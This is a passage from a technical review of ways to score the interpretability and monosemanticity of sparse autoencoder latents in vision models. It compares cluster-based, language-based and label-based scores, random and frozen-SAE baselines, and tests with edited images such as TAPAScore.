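One way to tell "striped" from "cellphones and rulers" is to check whether a latent's images fall into separate groups. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do this for the neurons of image classifiers, and the method also works for SAE latents. They take the images that activate a unit most strongly, crop each one to the part that mattered for the unit, and embed the crops with an outside encoder such as CLIP. They call the average similarity of the crops the unit's clarity. To measure polysemanticity, they use a clustering algorithm to split the embeddings into two groups, $V_1$ and $V_2$, then compare the groups' sums:

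$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{v \in V_1} v,\ \sum_{v \in V_2} v\Big).$$

Take 30 images for each invented latent, with embeddings of length 1. For cellphones and rulers, the two sums are at right angles, so the score is 1. For "striped", every pair has a similarity of 0.3, so any split into two groups of 15 gives

$$1 - \frac{15 \times 15 \times 0.3}{15 + 15 \times 14 \times 0.3} \approx 0.13.$$

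This separates two latents that MS could not. Summing the embeddings cancels much of what is specific to each image and keeps what the images share.

The score depends on which images the dataset contains. If the top images for "striped" were 15 zebras and 15 road crossings, with similarities of 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between them, the score would rise to 0.68. Clustering cannot show whether these are two concepts or two kinds of example of one concept, because deciding that requires knowing which concept to look for.

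Dreyer and colleagues tested their measures in user studies with more than 218 participants and found correlations above 0.74 between the computed scores and human judgements. The measures were often better than the participants at picking the odd one out of three concepts. Dreyer and colleagues caution that workers on Mechanical Turk, the crowdsourcing platform they used, are often in a hurry.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares two further scores by applying them to concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts from an image and then use only those concepts to predict its class. In some of these models, the concepts are SAE latents.

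Concept Polysemantic Entropy (CPE), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on language. For each latent, a vision-language model describes the highlighted regions of the 15 top images in short phrases. After merging phrases that mean the same thing, let $q_a$ be the share of description $a$ and $A$ the number of different descriptions. Then

$$\text{CPE} = -\frac{1}{\log A} \sum_a q_a \log q_a.$$

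The score is low when one description dominates and 1 when all are equally common. When there are very few descriptions, the method adds extra ones before this calculation. Because of the division by $\log A$, CPE measures how evenly the descriptions are spread more than how many there are. CPE also depends on how the vision-language model describes images. If the model described every zebra with the phrases "zebra", "stripes" and "grass", a latent for zebras would seem to have three meanings.

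Alshami and colleagues propose the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS), which uses DINOv2 features instead of descriptions. It also starts from the 15 top images. For each one, it averages the features over the regions that activated the latent, then sorts the results into two to six clusters. The silhouette of an image compares its average distance $a$ to the others in its cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

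$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average silhouette is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. For each latent, VPS chooses the number of clusters that gives the highest average silhouette, $s^\star$. A model's score is the share of its latents whose $s^\star$ reaches a threshold $\tau$.

The two scores conflict. All five models tested were highly polysemantic by CPE, and the two that use Matryoshka SAEs were among the worst. Those two were the least polysemantic by VPS. Alshami and colleagues prefer VPS partly because its results match earlier claims that these models have clear concepts. This is weak support, since a score is meant to test such claims.

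Alshami and colleagues' user study is better evidence. They asked 45 people to judge the polysemanticity of 60 concepts, and the participants agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rank correlation with human judgement was 0.51 for VPS and 0.18 for CPE. They report both correlations as statistically significant, with p-values of 0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE, but a sample of 60 concepts would give a p-value below 0.001 for VPS and about 0.18 for CPE. The support for VPS would then be stronger than reported, while CPE's agreement with people could be due to chance.

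VPS also mislabels latents whose 15 top images have nothing in common. Such images form no clear clusters, so the silhouette is low and VPS counts the latent as monosemantic. Alshami and colleagues also report semantic coherence, the average similarity of the highlighted regions, which can reveal such cases. On COCO, with a threshold of 0.10, VPS counted similar shares of concepts as polysemantic in two models, D-CBM (38%) and the Matryoshka model MSAE (39%), but average coherence was 0.19 for D-CBM and 0.35 for MSAE.

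The results also depend on the threshold and encoder. With two other encoders, the Matryoshka models still had the lowest scores at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10. At higher thresholds, the differences between models shrank and some rankings changed.

### The Tversky Monosemanticity Score

Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) uses no outside encoder. It compares images by the latents they activate. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled the similarity of two objects in terms of the features they share and the features only one of them has.

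A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training images. Let $B_n$ be the set of latents that are active on image $n$. The similarity of two images is

$$\text{TI}(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m \setminus B_n|}.$$

The numerator counts the latents that both images activate, and the last two terms count those that only one activates. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which gives the number of shared latents divided by the number active on at least one of the images. If two images each activate ten latents and share four, their similarity is 4/16 = 0.25. A latent's TMS is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

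This score measures whether a latent consistently occurs with the same other latents. Filus and Pokuciński give the example of a latent for bird wings, which often occurs with beaks and feathers. The reasoning works less well for attributes that appear in many settings. A zebra, a shirt and a road crossing have few other latents in common, so the "striped" latent would get a low TMS as well as a low MS. A latent that responded to both forks and candles could score well if most of its images showed dinner tables.

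TMS also depends on how sparse the code is. The latent being scored is always active on both images. If the images share no other active latents, their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05, with ten active latents per image, but only 1/127, or about 0.008, with 64. This may partly explain why TopK SAEs with ten active latents scored much higher than those with more.

Filus and Pokuciński compared TMS with MS on the DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2 SAEs from their probing experiments, 18 for each model. They used each model as the outside encoder for its own SAEs. For DINOv3, the rank correlation between the two scores across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2, and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. They attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to its anisotropy. The two scores can order latents differently. In one DINOv3 SAE, a latent for islands and musical instruments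 had a TMS of 0.12, while one for a mix of animals, textures, boats and food had a TMS of 0.05. Both had an MS of about 0.3, but the second latent's was higher.

They also tested whether the scores predict the effect of deleting latents:

1. Start with the linear probes from their accuracy comparison, trained on the sparse codes to recognise mini-ImageNet classes.
2. For each class, set the N latents with the largest probe weights to zero.
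3. Measure how much the accuracy on that class falls.
4. Across the 18 SAEs for each vision model, correlate this fall with the SAE's average TMS or MS.

| Latents deleted | DINOv3, TMS | DINOv3, MS | CLIP, TMS | CLIP, MS | BLIP2, TMS | BLIP2, MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

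Both scores are good predictors when few latents are deleted. TMS does better for CLIP, where anisotropy distorts MS the most, and MS does better for DINOv3. When 32 latents are deleted, neither score has a statistically significant correlation for CLIP.

These correlations compare whole SAEs, not individual latents, and the SAEs differ in sparsity. A code with only ten active latents spreads the evidence for a class over fewer latents, so deleting one should do more damage. Such codes also tend to have a higher TMS. Sparsity could therefore produce much of the correlation even if the coherence of a latent's images had no effect of its own. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would help separate the two explanations.

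### A score that uses labels

The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), proposed by Härle and colleagues in 2025 for language models, lies between these proxy scores and concept probing. As Filus and Pokuciński describe it, FMS requires labelled examples and measures how well a classifier detects a concept when latents are removed or added. If one latent carries the concept, removing it should make the classifier much worse, and adding other latents should improve it only slightly.

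The two invented codes on which a full probe reached 93% accuracy show the difference. Removing the single strong latent from one code lowers the probe's accuracy to chance, while removing one of the 100 weak latents from the other lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points.

FMS therefore depends on a named concept, as a sparse probe does, but it also measures how far that concept is confined to one latent. It does not require the images to look alike, so the "striped" latent could score well. However, the result of removing a latent depends on the rest of the code. If an SAE had two identical latents for "striped", removing only one would make no difference, although each responds to only one concept. FMS also shares the main limit of concept probing, which is that it cannot assess a latent whose concept has no labels.

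### The case for proxy scores

The main argument for proxy scores is that no list of concepts is complete. Many SAEs have thousands of latents, far more than CUB or COCO has labels. The parrot latent described earlier matches COCO's "bird" label poorly, but its MS can still be high. Dreyer and colleagues make the same point about linear probes and TCAV, which test only for the concepts a researcher expects and leave the rest of the model unexamined.

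Dreyer and colleagues found that several neurons that mattered for recognising an ox in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet matched none of the concepts on their list. The top images revealed neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which are correlated with oxen in the dataset. A test for horns and fur would have missed these neurons. The team found them by checking what their labels failed to explain, rather than with the polysemanticity score. But a clarity or polysemanticity score could help to decide which of thousands of unlabelled latents to inspect first.

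Proxy scores are also practical for comparing training methods because they don't need new annotations or a user study for each model. Dreyer and colleagues used theirs to test an L1 penalty on the neurons of image classifiers during training. The penalty made the neurons clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant.

These uses do not require a proxy score to identify a concept. A high score makes a latent a good candidate for inspection, but a person or a language model still has to describe what the images that activate it have in common. Labelled examples can then show whether the description is right, including on images where the latent is inactive.

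## Comparing the measures with random codes, with people and with each other

Researchers can check a measure of interpretability by applying it to a random code, which cannot have learned any concepts. If the random code scores about as well as a trained SAE, a high score is weak evidence that the SAE has learned concepts. Researchers have also compared the measures with human judgement and with one another.

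### Untrained SAEs and random activity

Klotz and colleagues ran this check with CLIP on CUB and COCO. They compared trained SAEs, pooling all designs and dictionary sizes, with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Unlike the random activations, the untrained SAE's latents still depend on the image.

They tested their matching score, the Monosemanticity Score (MS), the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) and two other measures. The edited-image score checks whether the matched latents switch on or off when an image generator adds a concept to a photograph or removes it. CKNNA (centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment) measures to what extent images that are close together in the embedding space stay close together in the sparse code.

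| Measure | Untrained SAE, compared with trained | Random activations, compared with trained |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, one latent or up to three | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| Edited-image score | Near zero | Near zero |
| MS | Little change | Little change |
| FMS | Little change on CUB, lower on COCO | Little change on CUB, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | Much higher | Lower |

The edited-image score separated the conditions best, partly because its chance level is zero. A random latent is as likely to switch on as off after an edit, so the changes cancel. Matching has a higher chance level. If a random latent is active on a fraction $f$ of the images and a concept appears in a fraction $c$, the precision is $c$ and the recall is $f$, so the F1 is about $2fc/(f+c)$. For $f$ = 12.5% and $c$ = 10%, this is 0.11, and choosing the best of many latents raises it.

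Random weighted sums of an embedding tend to preserve the distances between images, which may explain the rise in CKNNA. An untrained encoder can therefore keep neighbours together, and training may regroup the images. So CKNNA may measure neighbourhoods correctly and still be a poor guide to whether latents match concepts.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MS and FMS. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that these scores were not designed to evaluate a whole SAE, and they used the average over all latents as a substitute. Matching instead uses the best latent or set of latents for each concept and ignores the rest. Suppose 100 of an SAE's 1,000 latents have an MS of 0.9 and the rest have an MS of 0.5, the level for unrelated images in CLIP. The average is 0.54, barely above the 0.50 of an SAE with no good latents. A fairer test would compare the MS of only the matched latents.

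### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test for language-model SAEs. They trained SAEs as usual but kept one part random, in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions in the embedding space are random and never change. The encoder learns when to activate each latent.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
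- **Frozen encoder.** The random weights that determine what each latent responds to never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The sparse probes detect concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The editing score comes from RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The score is the average of success at changing one fact and success at leaving the others alone.

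| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probe accuracy, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Probe accuracy, five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Editing score | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability automatically. One language model described a latent based on the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% for guessing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

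Sparse probing can therefore fail this kind of test even though it uses labels. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. With one latent, the frozen-decoder SAE's gain over guessing is 87% of the trained SAE's gain, and the frozen-encoder SAE's is 62%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that chance matches in such a large dictionary inflate the probe scores.

Their results don't fully support their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, but neither does well on both. Across three model layers, two SAE designs and five versions of the baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of one-latent probes and in 20 of 30 for editing. The editing scores are also uninformative on two of the three layers, where even the trained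 SAEs reach only 0.51 to 0.53, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its limit leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum from 0.6 to 0.31. This lowered one-latent probe accuracy only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, which is better evidence that these measures do not depend much on the learned directions.

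Reconstruction separates trained from frozen SAEs more reliably. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. However, Korznikov and colleagues showed in a simulation that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without finding the right directions. They built each 100-dimensional input by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the directions, and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

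For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs only by eye. They looked at images that activated latents at different strengths, both for trained SAEs from four layers of CLIP and for SAEs with random weights. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### A frozen decoder on satellite images

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) measured the effect of a frozen decoder on embeddings of satellite images. They used AlphaEarth, which represents each 10-metre pixel of the Earth's land surface with 64 numbers, and Tessera, which uses 128. The SAEs had 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active per pixel.

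To calculate MS, they averaged each latent's activations over patches 640 metres wide and used an outside encoder to compare the patches' images. They also calculated the uniform level, which is the score of a latent that is equally active everywhere. This score equals the average similarity of all pairs of images.

| | Uniform level | Frozen decoder | Trained SAEs | Frozen decoder's share of the trained score above the uniform level |
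|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.463–0.472 | 83–87% |
| Tessera | 0.262 | 0.392 | 0.460–0.466 | 64–66% |

The average MS was higher for every trained SAE than for any of the three frozen-decoder SAEs, so the score is sensitive to the learned directions. But most of its rise above the uniform level comes from having a sparse code with a trained encoder. The highest MS of any latent, which papers sometimes report, did not reliably separate trained SAEs from frozen-decoder ones.

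Benson and colleagues also tested the latents against labels from land-cover and other maps, which they sorted into 20 groups such as water and cropland. A latent matched a group if its activation separated at least one class in the group from other pixels with an AUC of at least 0.65, or at most 0.35 if the latent was less active on the class. The median coordinate of the AlphaEarth embedding matched 12 groups. In a trained Matryoshka SAE, 88% of the latents matched at most one group, but 89% did with a frozen decoder, so the 88% figure is not strong evidence that the trained latents are monosemantic.

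Sparsity explains both figures. If a latent is active on a fraction $t$ of the pixels in a class, its AUC for that class is at most $0.5 + t/2$, so it must be active on at least 30% of the class's pixels to reach 0.65. The average latent is active on only 1.6% of all pixels. Most latents therefore match nothing. In the Matryoshka SAE, 80% matched no group and only 8% matched exactly one. A count of latents that match "at most one concept" includes those that match none.

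### Untrained and partly frozen SAEs are different baselines

Klotz and colleagues found that matching scores were clearly lower for untrained SAEs, but Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse probing scores hardly fell for SAEs with frozen decoders. These results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of model and very different dictionary sizes, and because their baselines differ in how much they can learn.

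Sparse probes, matching and MS use only the latents' activity, which comes from the encoder. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, so the activity can adapt to the data even though the decoder's directions are random. For these measures, the frozen encoder is the closest of the three partly frozen baselines to an untrained SAE, because training can change only the thresholds of its latents.

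Benson and colleagues tested both baselines on AlphaEarth. They counted how many of 159 map classes at least one latent could detect, using BatchTopK SAEs of the same size and sparsity.

| Code | Classes detected with an AUC of at least 0.60 | At least 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 140 | 116 |
| Frozen decoder, trained encoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained SAE | 120 | 88 |

At the stricter threshold, the trained SAE detects 28 more classes than the untrained one but only six more than the frozen decoder. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap of six could be noise. The 64 coordinates of the original embedding detect 147 classes, more than any of the three codes, although each coordinate also responds to many other things.

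A frozen decoder is probably harder to beat when the embedding has few dimensions, because some random direction is then likely to lie close to any given direction. Among 1,024 random directions in AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.41. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest has a similarity of about 0.09. This may also be why the frozen decoder did less well on Tessera, which has twice as many dimensions as AlphaEarth.

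If an SAE scores higher than an untrained one, training has improved it. To attribute the improvement to the directions it learned, researchers also have to compare it with an SAE trained with a frozen decoder. Klotz and colleagues did not make this second comparison, so it is unclear how much of the matching score on CUB and COCO depends on learned directions. A high score for a frozen-decoder SAE can still be valid, because its encoder may have learned to detect umbrellas, for example. A probe that finds an umbrella latent would then be right, but its success can't show that the SAE found the direction the vision model uses for umbrellas.

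### An automated interpretability score for images

The automated score in Korznikov and colleagues' tests needs text, because a language model has to read the examples that activate a latent. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the idea to vision by turning images into captions:

1. Train an SAE on patch embeddings.
2. Cut each image into a 4-by-4 grid. A captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describes the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 cells.
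3. For one latent, take the ten images with the highest average activation. Give a language model the captions of five of them, with the latent's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the latent responds to.
4. Give the language model this explanation and the captions of the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in every cell.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the latent's autointerpretability score.

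An SAE's score is the average over 200 of its most active latents. Like MS, the method needs no list of concepts, but it also produces a description that a person can check.

One of Chiaburu and colleagues' printed examples shows how the score can overstate an explanation's accuracy. The language model's explanation was that a latent responded to green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual activations. Yet one of the cells used to produce this explanation showed a blue sky with clouds and had an activation of 6, while a cell of green grass had 5. Half of the test images are chosen because they strongly activate the latent, and the other half are random. An explanation can therefore score well by distinguishing the two groups, even if it is wrong about which part of an image matters.

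The score can also be too low. Captions lose visual detail, so a latent for a particular feather pattern may look the same as many others once the captioner has written "brown and white feathers". A fixed grid can cut an object in half. Chiaburu and colleagues warn that a low score may come from errors in the captions, the explanation or the predictions rather than from the latent. They confirmed that the captions matter by shuffling them, which lowered the average score of one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01. However, they did not test an untrained SAE or one with frozen parts, and the similar score for language models barely fell with a soft-frozen decoder.

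### A small comparison with people

Chiaburu and colleagues gave people the same task as the language model for two latents, one for branches and one for water. The participants saw images instead of captions, and rated each cell as low, medium or high. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. The other five gave either no explanation or a very vague one.

Six of the 20 test images had no activation in any cell, so no correlation could be calculated for them. Across the remaining 14, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at r = 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

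| Latent | Language model's score | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The interval includes both weak and very strong relationships. The correlation also compares images, not latents. It suggests that images that are easy for the language model tend to be easy for people too. A study of whether people would rank latents in the same order as the score does would need many more than two latents, including some without a clear meaning.

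The human studies also used different tasks. Participants in Pach and colleagues' and Colin and colleagues' experiments only judged which images looked alike or belonged together. Chiaburu and colleagues had participants name a concept and show where it was in the image, which is closer to what researchers do when they interpret a latent. This task is also slow, taking participants 25 minutes on average for two latents.

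### Do the measures agree?

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the autointerpretability score for 27 SAEs, covering every combination of three designs (ReLU, TopK and MP-SAE), three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer, ViT) and three datasets (CUB, Caltech-101 and 100 classes of ImageNet). They compared it with MS and with five structural measures, which describe the code or the dictionary without asking what the latents mean:

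- the share of the embeddings' variance that the SAE reproduces
- the share of latents that are active
- coherence, the highest cosine similarity between any two latents' directions
- the out-of-distribution score, which is high when the directions are far from any real embedding
- connectivity, the share of pairs of latents that are ever active on the same image

The share of active latents, coherence and the out-of-distribution score all correlated with one another, with absolute correlations above 0.6. No other pair of measures correlated this strongly, including pairs with MS or the autointerpretability score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to show that an SAE is interpretable.

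The published values give a correlation of about −0.33 between MS and the autointerpretability score. If the 27 SAEs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.63 to 0.06, which rules out a strong positive relationship in this set of SAEs. But the way the study calculated MS could be enough to make the correlation negative.

| SAE design | Latents active per patch, out of 12,288 | Autointerpretability score | MS |
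|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 6,150 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | About 2,450 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| MP-SAE | About 100 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

Chiaburu and colleagues used the version of MS that divides by the number of image pairs, which gives a score near zero to any latent that is active on few images. As expected, the sparsest design, MP-SAE, has the lowest scores. The same problem explains why their scores are far below those Pach and colleagues reported, a gap that Chiaburu and colleagues link to training on patches instead of whole images.

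The choice of outside encoder adds another distortion. The MS calculation used SigLIP to compare images for SAEs trained on ViT, ViT for SAEs trained on DINOv2, and DINOv2 for SAEs trained on SigLIP. For all nine combinations of design and dataset, MS was highest for SAEs trained on ViT and lowest for those trained on SigLIP. This could reflect how similar each outside encoder's embeddings of unrelated images are, rather than a difference between the SAEs.

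The ReLU and TopK SAEs are also unusual because their codes have more active latents than the embeddings have dimensions (384 or 768). Only the MP-SAE codes are sparse in the usual sense. The ReLU SAEs may not have learned much of a dictionary. All six trained on ViT or SigLIP have a coherence of 0.2111, whatever the dataset, and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would be expected to have a coherence of about 0.21. This suggests that training left the directions close to a shared random starting point, as in a soft-frozen decoder. Yet these SAEs had much higher autointerpretability scores than the TopK ones.

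Some of the structural measures hardly varied across the SAEs, so they had little chance of correlating with anything. Connectivity was exactly 1 for 23 of the 27 SAEs, and every SAE reproduced at least 89% of the variance. These measures might still predict differences between SAEs in a more varied set.

Even without these problems, low correlations would not show that any of the measures is wrong. The invented "striped" latent had a low MS and a perfect F1, while the one-species latent had a high MS and a poor F1, and all four numbers were correct because MS and F1 measure different things. Low correlations do mean that researchers cannot substitute one measure for another, so an SAE with a high average MS may still lack latents for the concepts they care about. To tell which measure is right about a particular latent, they need other evidence, such as labels or human judgement.

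Comparing whole SAEs can also hide agreement between measures on single latents. Each of Chiaburu and colleagues' 27 data points is an average over many latents. Two measures could rank the latents within each SAE in nearly the same order and still rank the SAEs themselves differently, for instance because one depends more on sparsity. Filus and Pokuciński avoided this problem by comparing MS with their own score within each SAE. Comparing MS with the autointerpretability score in the same way, using the version of MS that divides by the weights, would better test whether the two agree.

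## Testing matched latents by changing one thing in the image

Matching and sparse probing both depend on which things appear together in a set of photographs. If most of the sports balls in a dataset are on tennis courts, a latent for tennis courts will match the label "sports ball" well. A latent for balls would be active on nearly the same photographs, so the two latents are hard to distinguish using the labels alone. Removing the ball from a photograph can distinguish them, because it should turn off a ball latent but leave a court latent active.

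Klotz and colleagues tested matched latents with pairs of images that differ in one attribute or object. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so they made them by editing real photographs with an image generator, Flux2. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten "2" and a handwritten "3", which also differ in style and stroke width. It instead pairs existing images so that the embeddings in each pair are as close as possible. This assumes that images with similar embeddings are alike in everything except the concept, which is awkward if the aim is to find out what the embedding contains.

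### Making and checking the image pairs

For the bird dataset, synCUB, Flux2 received a base photograph and a reference photograph of a bird with the desired attribute. The prompt was to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. A typical edit turns a solid breast into a spotted one, which removes one labelled attribute and adds another. The photographs cover 33 of CUB's classes, and the attributes are common ones that annotators labelled with high confidence.

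The COCO version, synCOCO, only removes objects, because adding them would often produce implausible scenes, such as a car where a table had been. In each photograph, Klotz and colleagues chose the object category with the fewest instances, or the largest object if there was a tie, and had Flux2 remove every instance.

They then trained a classifier for each dataset on its original labels. They flagged a pair if the classifier got the changed label wrong on either image. The classifiers were not very accurate, especially on edited images, so a flag only meant that a person should check the pair.

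| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Checked by people | Flagged pairs only | Every pair in the final set |
| Final pairs | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Concepts covered | 43 attributes | 79 objects |

For synCOCO, the reviewers rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They rejected every pair for one category, the computer mouse. For synCUB, they removed 130 flagged pairs and kept all the unflagged ones without looking at them.

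To estimate how many errors remained, Klotz and colleagues mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs from each dataset and reviewed them again without knowing which had been flagged. They rejected 10.7% of the unflagged synCUB pairs, so about one in ten unflagged pairs in that dataset is probably faulty. They also rejected 20.7% of the flagged synCUB pairs, but the original review had removed only about 8%, so some faulty flagged pairs probably remain too.

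If 10% of the edits changed nothing, an SAE that responded perfectly to the rest would lose 10% of its score. Edits that change more than the intended thing are worse, because they can switch a latent on or off for the wrong reason. Since every SAE is tested on the same pairs, these errors should affect comparisons between SAEs less than their individual scores.

### TAPAScore

Klotz and colleagues call their edited-image score the targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore. A concept's matched set (the latents that matching assigned to it on the original photographs) counts as active if at least one of them is above zero. Let $m(x)$ be 1 if the set is active on the original image $x$ and 0 if it is not, and let $\hat{x}$ be the edited image. For the concept that the edit adds and the one that it removes, the changes are

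$$\delta_{\text{add}} = m_{\text{add}}(\hat{x}) - m_{\text{add}}(x), \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = m_{\text{rem}}(\hat{x}) - m_{\text{rem}}(x).$$

Averaging each change over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

In an example pair of images, a solid breast becomes spotted. Three latents (A, B and C) match "spotted breast" and two (D and E) match "solid breast".

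| Matched set | Original image | Edited image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted breast (A, B, C) | None active: 0 | B active: 1 | +1 |
| Solid breast (D, E) | D and E active: 1 | D active: 1 | 0 |

This pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1. Latent E correctly switched off, but this adds nothing because D stayed on. If D had also switched off, the second change would have been −1 and the pair would have contributed 1 − (−1) = 2.

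TAPAScore can therefore range from −2 to 2 on synCUB. On synCOCO, where nothing is added, Klotz and colleagues set $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ to zero, so the range is −1 to 1. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable, because 0.5 is a quarter of the maximum on synCUB but half the maximum on synCOCO.

The removal term also equals the matched set's recall (the share of original images on which it is active) minus its false-positive rate (the share of edited images on which it is still active). A latent that responds only to umbrellas but detects just 30% of them can score at most 0.30 on synCOCO. A low score can therefore mean that a latent responds to something other than the target concept or that it misses most examples of that concept.

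### Results by design and dictionary size

Klotz and colleagues calculated TAPAScore for the SAEs from their matching experiments. The table shows how the score changed as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, mainly for matched sets of up to three latents.

| SAE | synCUB, CLIP | synCUB, DINOv2 | synCOCO, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Peaks at 256–512, then falls less steeply | Rises, then falls at large sizes |
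| BatchTopK | Follows the matching score | Fairly stable | Rises, then falls at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | Follows the matching score | Highest at the largest sizes | Rises up to 2,048, but lower overall than the other designs |
| JumpReLU | Fluctuates around a stable level | Peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately | Falls only at 4,096 |

The matching score and TAPAScore diverge most clearly for TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of CUB. The matching score kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then dropped. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the larger dictionaries agree better with the labels without encoding the attributes themselves.

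That explanation is plausible, but a fall in recall could produce the same pattern. In a larger TopK dictionary, the average latent is active on fewer images. The example below uses 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show the attribute, and assumes that the latents respond to edited images as they do to ordinary photographs without the attribute.

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
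| Active on photographs with the attribute | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Active on photographs without it | 140 of 900 | 24 of 900 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Recall minus false-positive rate | 0.44 | 0.33 |

F1 rises because precision doubles, and the removal term of TAPAScore falls because recall drops. Neither latent activates in response to something that merely co-occurs with the attribute. Reporting recall on the original images next to TAPAScore would show how much of the decline comes from missed examples.

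Across all designs and dictionary sizes, SAEs with higher matching scores tended to have higher TAPAScores on synCUB. The correlation was strongest when the pursuit selected latents with β = 0.5. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for the pursuit and negative for single latents, because matching scores kept rising at large dictionary sizes while TAPAScores fell. A good matching score on COCO is therefore a poor predictor of how an SAE will respond when an object is removed from the image.

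Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes as the best compromise between the two measures. The CLIP results support this better than the DINOv2 results. For DINOv2, the declines on synCOCO were mild, and the Matryoshka SAEs did best on synCUB with the largest dictionaries. In a separate test of TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, TAPAScore was highest with 16 active latents per image on synCUB and 32 on synCOCO, and matching also did well at these levels.

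### Drift on attributes that the edit left alone

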